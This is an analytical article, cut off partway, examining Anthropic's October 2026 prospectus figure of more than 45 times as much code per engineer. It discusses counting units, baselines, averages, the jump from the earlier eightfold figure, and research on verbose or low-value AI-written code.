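# Anthropic's October 2026 figure for code contributed per engineer

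## What Anthropic reported in October 2026 and how code output is counted

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, published the prospectus for its first public sale of shares on 26 October 2026. In it, Anthropic reported that the amount of code added to its codebase per engineer per day from July to September 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 level. It also reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. A code contribution is code that an engineer, or an AI working for one, adds to a company's shared codebase, though companies differ in what they count.

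The 45 is code output per person in one period divided by code output per person in a baseline period. It doesn't measure productivity, which is the amount of useful work people get done for the effort they put in. Code is a means to that work, so a company could produce 45 times as much code and get three times as much done, or ten times, and the code count would be the same.

### The filing and its wording

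A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. Most of an S-1 is the prospectus, which investors read before they buy. The first version of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October. Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* that Anthropic had left the price range and the number of shares blank, and that the registration had not yet taken effect. The company filed an amended version, an S-1/A, on 2 November.

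Both versions include the 45-fold figure. *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), a story by the Spanish news agency Europa Press, has the fullest wording in the press, taken from the amended version. According to the story, the average daily volume of code contributed to the codebase per engineer in the three months to 30 September 2026 was "más de 45 veces el volumen medio diario" (more than 45 times the average daily volume) of the year to 31 December 2024.

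The dates and the baseline are clear, but the unit is not. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, an article for the Argentine news site Infobae based on the original filing, found no definition of "contribution" in the prospectus. It might be a line of code, a single modification or a whole set of changes. He also found nothing on how much of Claude's code goes into live use without human edits. The sentence about the 45-fold rise does not specify who counts as an engineer, whether "daily" means working days or all days, or whether a few very large contributors account for most of the average.

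Anthropic gave a general warning that it calculates several of its operating metrics from internal systems and that no third party has verified them. Montoro traces the 90% figure to those internal records, and the 45-fold figure almost certainly came from them too, since outsiders cannot see the company's codebase.

According to Montoro, Anthropic offered the figure as evidence that Claude amplifies its employees' work. Elsewhere in the prospectus, the company describes "closing the loop", in which each version of Claude helps to build the next by running experiments, preparing training data, carrying out automated evaluations and safety audits, and writing and reviewing code. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the AI industry writer Mowshowitz (2026) took this loop to be the core of the business plan. Investors who believe in the loop have a reason to pay more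 for the shares, and a very large multiple for code per engineer makes the loop easier to believe in. This is a reason to ask why the company chose this measure over others, but not a reason to think the figure is false.

A false number could expose Anthropic to lawsuits. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy registered shares can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sell the offering if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact when it took effect. They can also sue if it left out a fact that investors needed in order not to be misled. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company has almost no such defence. Courts tend to excuse vague optimism as sales talk, but "more than 45 times" is a specific claim with a start and end date. Anthropic therefore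 had more reason to be careful with this figure than with the one on its web page *When AI builds itself*, which put the multiple at eight in June 2026.

None of this requires Anthropic to pick an informative measure. SEC staff check whether the disclosure in a registration statement is adequate, but they do not audit a company's code repositories. Every prospectus must state that the commission has not passed judgment on its accuracy. Outside auditors audit the financial statements, which do not include a count of code. If Anthropic counted correctly under a generous definition, its statement is true, and omitting the definition would matter in court only if that misled investors about something material.

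### How code reaches a shared codebase

A company's programmers keep their shared code on a server, where a version-control system, usually Git, records every past state of it. An engineer who wants to change something starts a branch, which works like a private copy, and edits there. Every so often she saves a commit, a snapshot of her changes with a short note describing them. She then "pushes" her commits, or sends them to the server.

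When the change is ready, the engineer opens a pull request, which is a bundle of code changes submitted for review. Automatic tests run on it, and a colleague reads it, asks for corrections, and approves it once they are made. The engineer can merge the change into the shared codebase, which everyone else's work builds on, only after that approval. Merged code therefore leaves out much of what engineers write, including false starts, failed experiments and scripts that somebody ran once. It reaches users only when the company deploys it, and some of it never does.

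A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and edits code over many steps with little human input. Anthropic's is called Claude Code. An agent can take every step just described, up to and including the pull request, and another agent can review the result. The engineer may describe the task in a few sentences and come back an hour later to read what the agent did. Anthropic describes this change in the prospectus. In Montoro's account of it, engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work and write less code line by line.

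A company can count code at any point along this path, and it will get a different answer at each. For example, in June 2026 The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code going into Anthropic's production codebase, which runs the company's products and systems. Anthropic's leadership estimated at the time that Claude wrote more than 90% of all code, including scripts and experiments. When Anthropic wrote "over 90%" in October, it may have meant that Claude's share of production code had risen to that level, or it may have been using the broader count.

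Claude's share of the code also depends on what counts as written by Claude. If Claude drafts a function and an engineer rewrites a third of it, a company can credit Claude with the whole commit, the surviving two thirds, or nothing. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics*, which introduced a feature that lets customers track their own teams, counts code committed "with Claude's help". Helping with code is a looser standard than writing it, so this count will give Claude a larger share.

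### Lines, commits and pull requests

The oldest way to measure code is to count lines. A company that does this has to decide whether to count lines added, lines added minus lines deleted, or every line changed, and whether to include blank lines, comments and automatically generated files. Counting commits avoids these decisions, but one commit may fix a spelling mistake while another contains a month's work. Pull requests come closest to a finished unit of work, because somebody had to submit each one as ready for review, but their size depends on how strictly a team keeps them small.

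An invented example shows how much the totals can differ. An engineer adds a button that exports a table to a spreadsheet. She writes 180 new lines and deletes 60 old ones. Her change relies on an outside software library, so a tool adds 900 lines to a file that lists every such library and its version. She makes seven commits and submits the work as two pull requests, one for the export function and one for the button. When the company's system merges the pull requests, it squashes the commits in each into one.

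| What the company counts | Total for the button |
|---|---|
| Lines she added herself | 180 |
| Lines she added, minus lines she deleted | 120 |
| All lines added, with the automatic file | 1,080 |
| Commits before merging | 7 |
| Commits after merging | 2 |
| Pull requests | 2 |

Every row describes the same button. If the company began to include automatic files in its line count, its output would appear to rise sixfold. If it stopped squashing commits, its commit count would rise three and a half times. An output multiple avoids this distortion only when the company uses the same counting rule in both periods and its coding habits have not changed in between. Coding agents change those habits a great deal. They may save commits more often than a person would, split work into more pull requests, or use more lines for the same function.

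Real totals differ just as widely. GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code, announced record numbers of commits and pushes in its annual review, *Octoverse* (2026). EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) gives totals of 17.9 billion pushes and 1.3 billion merged pull requests for the twelve months to 30 September 2026. Either total could be used in good faith to show how busy the world's programmers are, but there were about fourteen pushes for each merged pull request.

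On the page about its contribution metrics, Anthropic calls pull requests "an incomplete measure of developer velocity", but a close proxy for what engineering teams care about. The October sentence refers to a "volume" of code, which fits lines or some other measure of size better than it fits pull requests. If the unit is lines, the 45-fold figure uses the count that is easiest to inflate unintentionally.

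### What an average hides, and who is an engineer

"Average daily volume per engineer" is most naturally read as a mean, which is the total amount of code divided by the number of engineers and the number of days. A mean can rise a lot even if most engineers' output stays the same. For example, suppose ten engineers each added 100 lines a day in 2024, and two years later nine of them still add 100 while the tenth runs many agents that add 44,100. The total is then 45,000 lines a day and the mean is 4,500, which is 45 times the 2024 level, but the median, or the output of an engineer in the middle of the ranking, is still 100.

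Anthropic's engineers are surely not distributed like that. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026), a study of the company by its own staff, tracked individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The growth in the average therefore doesn't come only from hiring different people. But an average rise can still be very uneven between employees, and coding agents are a particular reason to expect that. Typing speed used to limit how far the most prolific engineer could get ahead of the others, but it doesn't limit someone who supervises twenty agents.

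One large project can do the same to a single quarter. If a team has agents translate an old system into a new programming language, hundreds of thousands of lines may enter the codebase within days. Such a project affects a full-year average less. Anthropic compared three months of 2026 with all twelve months of 2024, so one-off projects can affect the recent figure more than the baseline.

The definition of an engineer matters because engineers are no longer the only people who produce code. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour worked by employees, and that non-technical staff also used agents heavily. They measure code per person, whereas the prospectus reports code per engineer, so the two figures can diverge.

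In a hypothetical company, 1,000 engineers together added 100,000 lines a day in 2024, or 100 each. By 2026 the engineers add 3.5 million lines a day, and 500 other employees, such as researchers, analysts and product managers, add another million through their agents. Dividing all the code by the number of engineers gives 4,500 lines each, or 45 times the 2024 figure. Counting only the engineers' own code gives 3,500 lines, or 35 times. Dividing all the code by all 1,500 contributors gives 3,000 lines, or 30 times. All three calculations are correct, but the choice of method can lower the multiple by up to a third, and the published sentence does not make clear which method was used.

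Changes in staffing also affect the average. Wilmers and colleagues report that junior positions make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring than before. If experienced engineers direct more agents than beginners do, the average rises as the mix shifts toward them, even if no individual engineer's output changes. This could explain only a modest part of a 45-fold increase.

### Putting the two figures together

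Anthropic's two headline claims look like separate facts, but they constrain each other. Call Claude's share of the code *s*. If total output per engineer is 45 times the 2024 level, the part that Claude did not write is

45 × (1 − *s*)

times the 2024 level. With *s* at exactly 90%, that comes to 4.5. In other words, if both figures used the same count, the code that did not come from Claude would by itself be four and a half times everything an engineer produced in 2024.

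This result is strange because Anthropic says its engineers have largely moved from writing code to directing and reviewing it. One would expect them to write less by hand than in 2024, or at most about the same amount. If Claude's share is 95%, the handwritten code per engineer is still 2.25 times the 2024 level. It falls to the 2024 level only when Claude's share reaches 1 − 1/45, or about 97.8%, and at 99% it is a little under half that level.

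The 2024 baseline also included some code by Claude, but this makes little difference. The Decoder reported that Claude's share of production code was in the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. If the share was 3%, people wrote 97% of the 2024 total. With Claude's share at 90%, the remainder is then 4.6 times what people wrote in 2024, compared with 4.5 times in the simpler calculation.

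The simplest explanation is that "over 90%" means well over 90%. Anthropic gave only a minimum, and a share of 98% would be consistent with it. The company may have reported the less striking number because lawyers who draft a prospectus like round minimums that nobody can dispute. The multiple is also a minimum. If the true multiple is 50, Claude's share has to reach 98% for the remaining code per engineer to fall to the 2024 level.

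Another possibility is that automated tools, rather than people or Claude, produced much of the remainder. Software projects contain plenty of such code, including lists of outside libraries, files that one program generates for another, and automatic reformatting across thousands of files at a time. If Anthropic includes this material in its total but does not credit Claude with it, the remainder can grow quickly even while people write hardly any code. This explanation is somewhat plausible because agents that build more software also trigger more of this automatic output.

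Alternatively, the two figures may measure different things, since one claim is about "contributions" and the other about a "volume" of code. If Claude makes 90% of the commits, and its typical commit has five times as many lines as a typical human one, then Claude's 90 out of every 100 commits have as many lines as 450 human commits. Claude's share of the lines is then 450 out of 460, or 97.8%, almost exactly the share at which people write as much code as they did in 2024. The two figures would therefore be consistent if the share counts commits and the multiple counts lines, which is plausible.

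The figures also cover different periods, which makes the puzzle slightly worse. The share is for September alone, while the multiple covers July to September. If both were rising over the summer, Claude's share for the whole quarter was lower than in September, which leaves a larger remainder. Using September alone does not help, because output that month would then have been above the quarterly average.

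In the second quarter, Anthropic's figures were a multiple of eight over 2024 and a Claude share of 80%, which put code from people and other tools at 1.6 times the 2024 level. That is high but not absurd. For it to have stayed at 1.6 times in the third quarter, Claude's share would have had to be about 96.4%. Either the share rose well past 90%, or something in the counting changed, or, least plausibly, people and other tools suddenly began to produce nearly three times as much code as they had a few months before.

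Still, the remainder not attributed to AI can really grow, and it appears to have done so on GitHub, on a far larger scale. According to EconoTimes, AI agents wrote the first draft of 17% of the site's pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. The September share amounted to 110 million pull requests, roughly six times as many as agents had started in March. These figures imply that March had about 108 million pull requests in all, some 90 million of which did not start with an agent. If the September share was between 40% and 45%, the number that did not start with an agent was between 134 and 165 million, an increase of at least half in six months. These are totals for the whole site, not figures per person, so new users may explain much of the growth. People may also have used AI in ways that GitHub does not register as an agent's draft. Similarly, some of the code that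 Anthropic does not attribute to Claude may not have been typed by a person.

### From a count of code to "productivity"

Most of the coverage led with the 90%. Montoro put the 45-fold figure in the line under his headline, where he also noted that the company does not specify what counts as a contribution. Europa Press tied the figures to Anthropic's warning that AI progress might be about to accelerate drastically. The French trade publication LeMagIT went further than the filing with its headline, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), which means that Claude now writes 90% of Claude's own code. Anthropic's claim covers contributions to the whole company's code, much of which has to do with customers, billing, security or internal tools. Mowshowitz did not include the code count in the ten takeaways from the filing that opened his reading.

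The clearest slip was in a Brazilian article, TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026). Its headline said that Claude writes 90% of Anthropic's code "with productivity 45 times greater", and its summary for search engines also said that productivity had shot up 45-fold. But the text of the article reported 45 times more code per engineer, and added that Anthropic stresses that the figure measures the volume of code, not an equivalent gain in engineering productivity.

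If that caveat is in the filing, it would matter a good deal to readers and to any later argument about whether the figure misled investors. But TecStudio took its story from another technology site, Wccftech, and did not quote Anthropic's words, and Europa Press, which quoted the 45-fold sentence, did not mention a caveat. The caveat would also be slightly at odds with Montoro's report that the company presents the number as evidence of Claude amplifying its employees' work, although "amplify" is loose enough that both could be true.

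The amended filing contains a better reason to keep code and productivity apart. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the dangers of its models, includes a threshold for drastically accelerated progress due to AI. According to TecStudio, the company crosses it if an AI system could replace its entire research workforce at competitive cost, or if AI helps double the overall pace at which AI capabilities advance. In the passage Europa Press quotes, Anthropic wrote that it might reach the threshold imminently, based on its expectations for future models and not on current ones. The same document therefore reported 45 times as much code per engineer while treating a doubling of progress as still to come. Progress in AI also depends on computing power, so engineers could become far more productive without doubling it. But if Anthropic's engineers really got 45 times as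 much done, it would be odd for its research not to move even twice as fast.

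## Anthropic's earlier counts and the jump from 8 to 45

Anthropic had published several counts of its code before it filed to sell shares. They differ in units, starting dates and the groups of people covered, so they don't form a single series. But they show how fast output was growing before the summer of 2026, which is the best available comparison for the October figure.

### The argument over 90% in 2025

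In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. In September he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. He later told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the 90% prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei replied that it was true on many teams, but not uniformly. Several news stories left out that qualification.

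The most careful check came in October, in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Redwood drew on Amodei's public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees, and concluded that the answer depended on which code was counted. Claude's share of merged lines averaged more like 50% across the company, and only a minority of teams had reached 90%. Its share of all code that was at all useful, including scripts run once, was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

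These were an outsider's estimates, and no published data supported them. Still, the estimate of 50% for October 2025 fits well between Anthropic's later figures for its share of merged code, a few percent before February 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026.

AI companies train their models partly by having them attempt programming exercises, which produces huge amounts of code that nobody will ever use. Redwood excluded this code from its count, along with code that is really training data. It included software that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, such as web pages for viewing experiment results, provided that an employee might plausibly have written it. A company that counted even a little of the training code could report almost any multiple.

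Redwood Research argued that if Anthropic considered the share important, it should publish the number somewhere more credible than an interview, such as the technical report that accompanies a new model, and explain how it measured the share. Anthropic did much of this in its June 2026 essay. The October prospectus is a more serious document, but press coverage of it includes less detail about the method.

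### From pull requests to lines

The first count of output per person came on 2 December 2025. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reported that engineers merged 67% more pull requests per day, or 1.67 times as many, after the company adopted Claude Code across its engineering organisation. Anthropic repeated the 67% figure in January 2026 when it launched its contribution metrics for customers, and added that its teams were writing 70–90% of their code with Claude Code's assistance.

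Neither page gives a date for the "before" or the "after". Claude Code came out in February 2025, and the December study surveyed employees in August, so the comparison may cover only about half a year. The January post probably repeats the earlier measurement.

Anthropic then published the eightfold figure on 4 June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, an essay about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic had changed the unit from pull requests to lines of merged code. It reported that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines per day as in 2024.

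The essay's chart shows an average, although "typical engineer" suggests a median. Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined the chart that summer. He found that Anthropic had divided the code by the number of "active contributors", each defined as "a distinct author in the trailing twelve months". Somebody who merged one small fix the previous autumn, or a salesperson who has built a small tool with Claude's help, therefore counts as much as somebody who merges code every day.

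The chart runs from the second quarter of 2021. Its recent values, with the October figure added at the end, are roughly as follows.

| Quarter | Code per person, as a multiple of the 2024 level | Rise on the quarter before |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 1.2 | |
| April–June 2025 | 1.5 | 1.3-fold |
| July–September 2025 | 1.9 | 1.3-fold |
| October–December 2025 | 2.5 | 1.3-fold |
| January–March 2026 | 5.8 | 2.3-fold |
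| April–June 2026 | 8 | 1.4-fold |
| July–September 2026 (October filing) | more than 45 | 5.6-fold |

In the essay's text, Anthropic gives only the 8 as a number, but it describes the same pattern. Lines per engineer were flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, and climbed more steeply in 2026. Kwa gives 2.5 and 5.8 for the two quarters before the last. The values for the first three quarters of 2025 are approximate bar heights from the chart.

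Anthropic attributes the first change in slope to Claude starting to run code itself. Before that, Claude suggested code and an engineer copied and pasted it. Anthropic attributes the second change to models that could work on their own for longer. In both cases, engineers handed over more of the work, which matters for explaining the summer jump.

Anthropic wrote that lines of code capture quantity over quality, and that the eightfold figure was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It also said that it doesn't reward employees for the number of lines they write. That removes one motive for padding, although an agent can write long code even without that incentive.

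Wilmers and colleagues used a third unit, commits per engineer, in their study of employment at the company, published on 16 October 2026, ten days before the prospectus. Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a detailed Korean summary of the study, reports that commits per engineer had reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level. 华尔街见闻, in its Chinese news account *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, reports that the fivefold rise took six months. The endpoint is approximate because Wilmers and colleagues drew a smoothed curve through the data.

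| Published | What Anthropic counted | Whose code | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, repeated in January 2026 | Pull requests merged per day | Engineers | Before Claude Code, undated | 1.67 times |
| June 2026 | Lines merged per day | Anyone who authored code in the past twelve months | 2024 | 8 times |
| 16 October 2026 | Commits | Engineers | December 2025 | 5.1 times |
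| 26 October 2026 | "Volume" of code per day | Engineers, undefined | 2024 | More than 45 times |

Only the June and October 26 figures have the same baseline and a similar unit, so they are the natural pair to compare.

### How far 45 lies above the trend

Lines per person grew 3.2-fold between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, or about 1.8-fold a quarter. Anthropic then reported a multiple of more than 45. One more quarter at the earlier rate would have brought it to about 14, and a repeat of the largest earlier rise, the 2.3-fold jump at the start of 2026, would have brought it to about 19.

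The dates explain a little of the jump. Anthropic published the essay almost four weeks before the second quarter ended, so the 8 can't cover the whole quarter. Kwa pointed out that if the figure covered roughly the first half, a simple exponential trend would put output at more than ten times the baseline by the end of June. But even from that starting point, growth of 1.8-fold a quarter gives an average of only about 14 times the baseline for July to September.

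Output also could not have been growing steadily at the new pace since spring. At 5.6-fold a quarter, output multiplies by almost 1.8 every month. For the second quarter to average 8, output would have been about 4 in April, 7 in May and 13 in June. But it averaged 5.8 from January to March, so it would have had to fall steeply in April. Either growth suddenly sped up at some point between late spring and late summer, or Anthropic began to count differently.

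### Stronger models and unattended agents

New models have coincided with sharp rises before. Kwa associates the early 2026 figure of 5.8 with Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic's employees used before its public release. He also mentions Fable, a newer Claude model that isn't on the June chart, so engineers probably had better models in the third quarter than in the second.

It is harder to see how better models alone could have multiplied output by 5.6. According to the June essay, the length of software task that AI models can complete on their own was doubling about every four months, which is a 1.7-fold increase per quarter. The essay also reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of Anthropic's most open-ended coding sessions in May. Raising that rate to 100% over the summer would have increased the number of successes per hundred attempts by less than a third.

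But a modest improvement in a model can change how people use it. An engineer who has to respond to an agent every few minutes can supervise only a few at once. If the agents can work for hours without her, she can start twenty in the morning and look at the results after lunch, so her output depends much less on her own hours.

According to Park's summary, agents in Anthropic employees' interactive sessions spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person to respond. An agent that never had to wait could do five times as much work in a session of the same length. That would account for most of the jump, even if agents worked no faster and employees ran no more sessions. Fivefold is an upper limit, because someone still has to decide what the agents should do, but it shows that a rise of that size in one quarter is not absurd.

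Employees also ran many more agents. 华尔街见闻 reports that agents' working hours first exceeded employees' hours in March 2026 and were six times employees' hours by August. The March total included fully autonomous agents and the August ratio did not, so the actual growth was more than sixfold in five months, or about threefold per quarter if it was spread evenly. This is the best public evidence that a real change in working habits accounts for at least part of the jump.

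The June essay includes an example of how much such work can raise one engineer's numbers. In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that together made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. Four years of work in one month is 48 times the human rate, close to the October figure. But Anthropic chose the example because it was striking, and an average of 45 would require something like it from the whole engineering staff all summer.

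Code review makes that difficult, because in principle somebody has checked every merged line. Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent half an hour a day reading her colleagues' changes. Reading with the same care and at the same speed, she would need four hours a day if output per engineer rose eightfold, which is unpleasant but possible, and 22.5 hours a day if it rose 45-fold.

Anthropic reported in June that human review had become a bottleneck, and that an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change before it could merge. If the 45 refers to merged lines, people can't have read most of them closely. Anthropic may have let the automated reviewer approve much more on its own over the summer. Much of the new code may also have been code that people don't read line by line. 华尔街见闻 reports that agents at Anthropic write test cases, maintain infrastructure and migrate codebases. Tests and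 migrations can add many lines that an engineer checks by running them.

Longer code for the same function is a less likely explanation. Kwa concluded that it could explain little of the earlier rise from 2.5 to 5.8 to 8. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and by informal accounts the newer models weren't much wordier than the older ones. The argument is stronger for the summer, because Claude's share of merged lines had already passed 80% in May. For longer code alone to explain the jump, with the rest of the code constant, Claude would have had to use almost seven times as many lines as in the spring to do the same things. Kwa does warn, though, that when agents produce so much code that nobody has time to read it, nobody stops it from becoming bloated.

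### Changes in the count

Descriptions of the June essay's baseline differ, which might suggest that Anthropic moved it. Anthropic compares current output with "2021-2025" near the top of the essay and with 2024 further down. Kwa gives the baseline as 2021–2024, and Fortune (2026) gives it as "before 2025". A chart caption in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives it as the time before coding agents.

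Most of these baselines are effectively the same, because output per person was flat from 2021 to 2024. Only "2021-2025" could make a difference, and Anthropic probably meant the years up to the start of 2025. If it included all of 2025, the 2021-2025 average, with each quarter weighted equally, would be about 1.16 times the 2024 level. The 8 would then be 9.3 on the October baseline, and the jump would shrink from 5.6-fold to 4.8-fold, so the baseline is not the main explanation for the jump.

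A change in who counts as an engineer could explain more of the jump. In June, Anthropic divided by everyone who had authored code in the past year. If in October it divided the same total by engineers alone, the multiple would rise, as it did from 30 to 45 for the invented company in the previous section. For this change alone to explain the whole jump, Anthropic would need to have gone from hardly more code authors than engineers in 2024 to 5.6 code authors for every engineer. That is hard to believe, even at a company where salespeople and lawyers use coding agents.

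Rapid hiring has a smaller effect on the same calculation. According to Park, the company tripled in size within a year. A new employee who merges her first change in the last week of June counts as an active contributor for the whole second quarter. If the number of authors grew as fast as the company, the June method divides by about 14% more people than were there on an average day. Dividing by the average number of engineers at work would correct this error, but it would also correct the 2024 baseline, because the company was growing then too.

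It is also possible that the population did not change. In the June essay, Anthropic wrote "engineer" in the text but counted contributors in the chart, and it may have done the same in October.

The remaining possibility is that the unit changed. Pull requests are a poor candidate, since they had risen only 1.67-fold by late 2025 and would have needed to rise another 27-fold to reach 45. Commits fit somewhat better. If commits per engineer had kept pace with lines until December 2025, they would have been at about three times the 2024 level, and the 5.1-fold rise over the next six months would have taken them to about 15 times that level by June. A switch from lines to commits would still leave a threefold rise to explain, and "volume" is an odd word for a number of commits.

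The more serious possibility is that Anthropic still counted lines in October but included more kinds of code. Its June share of more than 80% covered only production code, while its leaders' estimate of 90% or more also included scripts and experiments. If the October share includes scripts and experiments, the multiple may too.

The June figures show how much a wider count could matter. In the second quarter, the code that Anthropic did not credit to Claude was 1.6 times the 2024 total. If the wider count added only code by Claude and raised its share to 90%, the 1.6 would be a tenth of the total and the multiple for that quarter would be 16. At a 95% share, it would be 32. The true effect would be smaller, because employees also wrote scripts and experiments in 2024, and a consistent count would add those to the baseline. But a change of scope could plausibly double the multiple without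 anyone doing more work.

In a footnote to the June essay, Anthropic says that its system for crediting code to Claude has gaps and that the code not credited to Claude includes automatically generated code. On Redwood Research's estimate of 50%, this uncredited code was about 1.25 times the 2024 total in late 2025, so it rose only slowly until the second quarter of 2026. Unless Claude's share in the third quarter was well above 90%, the uncredited code then nearly tripled. Such a rise would be expected if the October count included a large new category of code, such as generated files.

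### What would settle it

The public record is enough to dismiss the baseline as an explanation for the jump, and it makes longer code an unlikely main cause. It isn't enough to separate the effect of stronger models from that of unattended agents, because each better model lets people leave their agents alone for longer, and Anthropic has published no figures for one with the other held constant. It also doesn't show how much of the jump was additional code and how much came from a change in how code was counted.

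Several ordinary changes could together have produced the jump without anything dramatic happening at Anthropic over the summer, because their effects multiply. If output kept growing 1.8-fold a quarter, a wider range of code doubled the count, and a narrower definition of engineer raised it by another half, the combined rise would be 1.8 × 2 × 1.5, or 5.4-fold. Alternatively, the company may have counted exactly as it did in June, and its engineers may have learned to run large numbers of agents within a few months. The growth in agent hours makes this second account more believable than the line counts alone would, but the difficulty of reviewing so much code makes it less believable, at least for code that people are supposed to read.

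Anthropic could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing the multiple for the second quarter of 2026 under the October counting rule. If that multiple is 8, the company merged 5.6 times as much code per engineer one quarter later. If it is 25, output grew 1.8-fold over the summer, in line with its earlier growth, and the rest of the jump came from how Anthropic counted.

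## What a count of code leaves out

Even if Anthropic counted code the same way in 2024 and 2026, and its engineers did add 45 times as much, they could have got far less than 45 times as much done. The new code may be longer than it needs to be, do things that hardly matter, or soon need repair or replacement. Much of an engineer's work also produces no code. Researchers have measured some of these effects, mostly in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read.

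### Longer code for the same function

Verbosity means extra lines of code written for the same function. The best evidence on its size comes from a trial in early 2025, in which METR decided at random whether developers could use AI on each of their tasks (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The trial is best known for finding that AI slowed developers down, but METR also had data on how much code they wrote. Ten developers had some tasks where AI was allowed and some where it wasn't, and on average they added 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines on the tasks where it was allowed (95% confidence interval). Kwa takes 1.83 as the central estimate, though he calls it "sketchy".

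Dividing 45 by these factors gives a multiple between 17.5 and 37, with a central estimate of about 25. Correcting for verbosity on this scale would remove up to three fifths of the code from the count, but the increase would still be very large.

Some of the extra lines in the trial came from extra work rather than padding. Developers had some choice in how much to do on a task, and a few told Becker and colleagues that they did more with AI, such as tedious changes they would otherwise have skipped. Other developers cut down the AI's code before submitting it. More than half said they often had to make major changes to clean it up, and one reported doing "a lot of simplifying". Their projects had strict standards, so a company that merges agents' code with less editing could end up with more surplus lines than the trial found. The trial also measured lines of code per hour of estimated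 work, using developers' advance estimates of how long each task would take without AI. Developers wrote 47% more code by this measure when AI was allowed, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16).

Surplus lines have several sources. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) compares agents' patches (sets of edits to existing code) with human solutions to the same problems. It has one category for comments that explain obvious code and another for wordy implementations, such as a loop written out in full where a built-in function would do. In *TRIM*, Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues (2026) found that agents also leave surplus lines behind as they search for a solution. An agent tries an edit, runs the tests, and tries something else if they fail, often without removing the earlier edits. In one repair of a memory leak in the Linux kernel, an agent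 changed 21 lines, of which only three were necessary, and those three were the same as the human fix.

Across four agents, Mathai and colleagues could remove between 17.9% and 32.9% of the length of such patches with almost no loss of correctness, so the agents had written about 1.2 to 1.5 times as many lines as their own solutions needed. The average over all repairs would be lower, because the researchers set aside patches with a single edit. On the other hand, their method only deletes edits and doesn't rewrite long-winded passages to be shorter.

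AI can also lower a line count. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) reports that AI-written code had roughly half as many lines as human code in each programming language compared, probably because it left out error handling, unusual cases and checks on inputs. Leaving out error handling makes code shorter but worse. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) reports more comments in AI-written files but more code duplicated between files in human work. Still, METR's range is the most relevant to Anthropic's figure, because it compares what the same developers merged with and without AI.

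### Code that nobody would have written by hand

When code takes less effort to write, people write code that was not worth writing before. Kwa gives three examples from METR: a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, a web page for following agents that run for a long time, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one quick check. All three may work well and contain no surplus lines, but they don't matter much.

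Developers who discussed Kwa's note online had similar experiences. One said that his team was producing a lot more code, but that many of the changes were of marginal value. The team was now limited mainly by its ideas for the product. It could test more ideas, and test them more easily, but it found good ones about as often as before. Another participant suspected that most of Anthropic's new code goes into products such as Claude Code. Such code can win customers while contributing very little to research, so its value depends on whether one is assessing Anthropic's business or the pace of AI progress.

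Nobody has measured how much of Anthropic's code is of this kind, but it could matter more than verbosity. Kwa considers a case in which AI speeds people up more than twentyfold on minor code that is 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. To apply this to the October figure, suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and now merges 4,500. If 500 of them are as valuable as her old code and the other 4,000 are worth 5% as much, her daily output is worth 700 of the old lines, or seven times what it was. If the 4,000 are worth 20% as much, her output is worth 13 times what it was.

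Nate Rush, one of the lead researchers on METR's trial, made a milder version of this argument in a comment that Kwa published with his note. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic's eightfold increase of June 2026 is closer to 2.5-fold. The same two discounts would reduce 45 to 15.

### Code that is soon rewritten

If engineers discard much of what agents write within weeks of merging it, a count of merged code includes both the discarded code and its replacement. An agent that merges 100 lines and rewrites them a month later adds 200 lines to the count but only 100 to the codebase.

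This worry goes back to GitClear, a company that analyses code repositories. It examined about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and reported that the share undone or revised within two weeks was rising as AI assistants spread. GitClear measured this trend across all code and did not compare AI code with human code. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) compared the two directly in *Will It Survive?*. They followed the lines that 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 open-source projects, about half of them from AI agents, until somebody changed the lines or 2025 ended.

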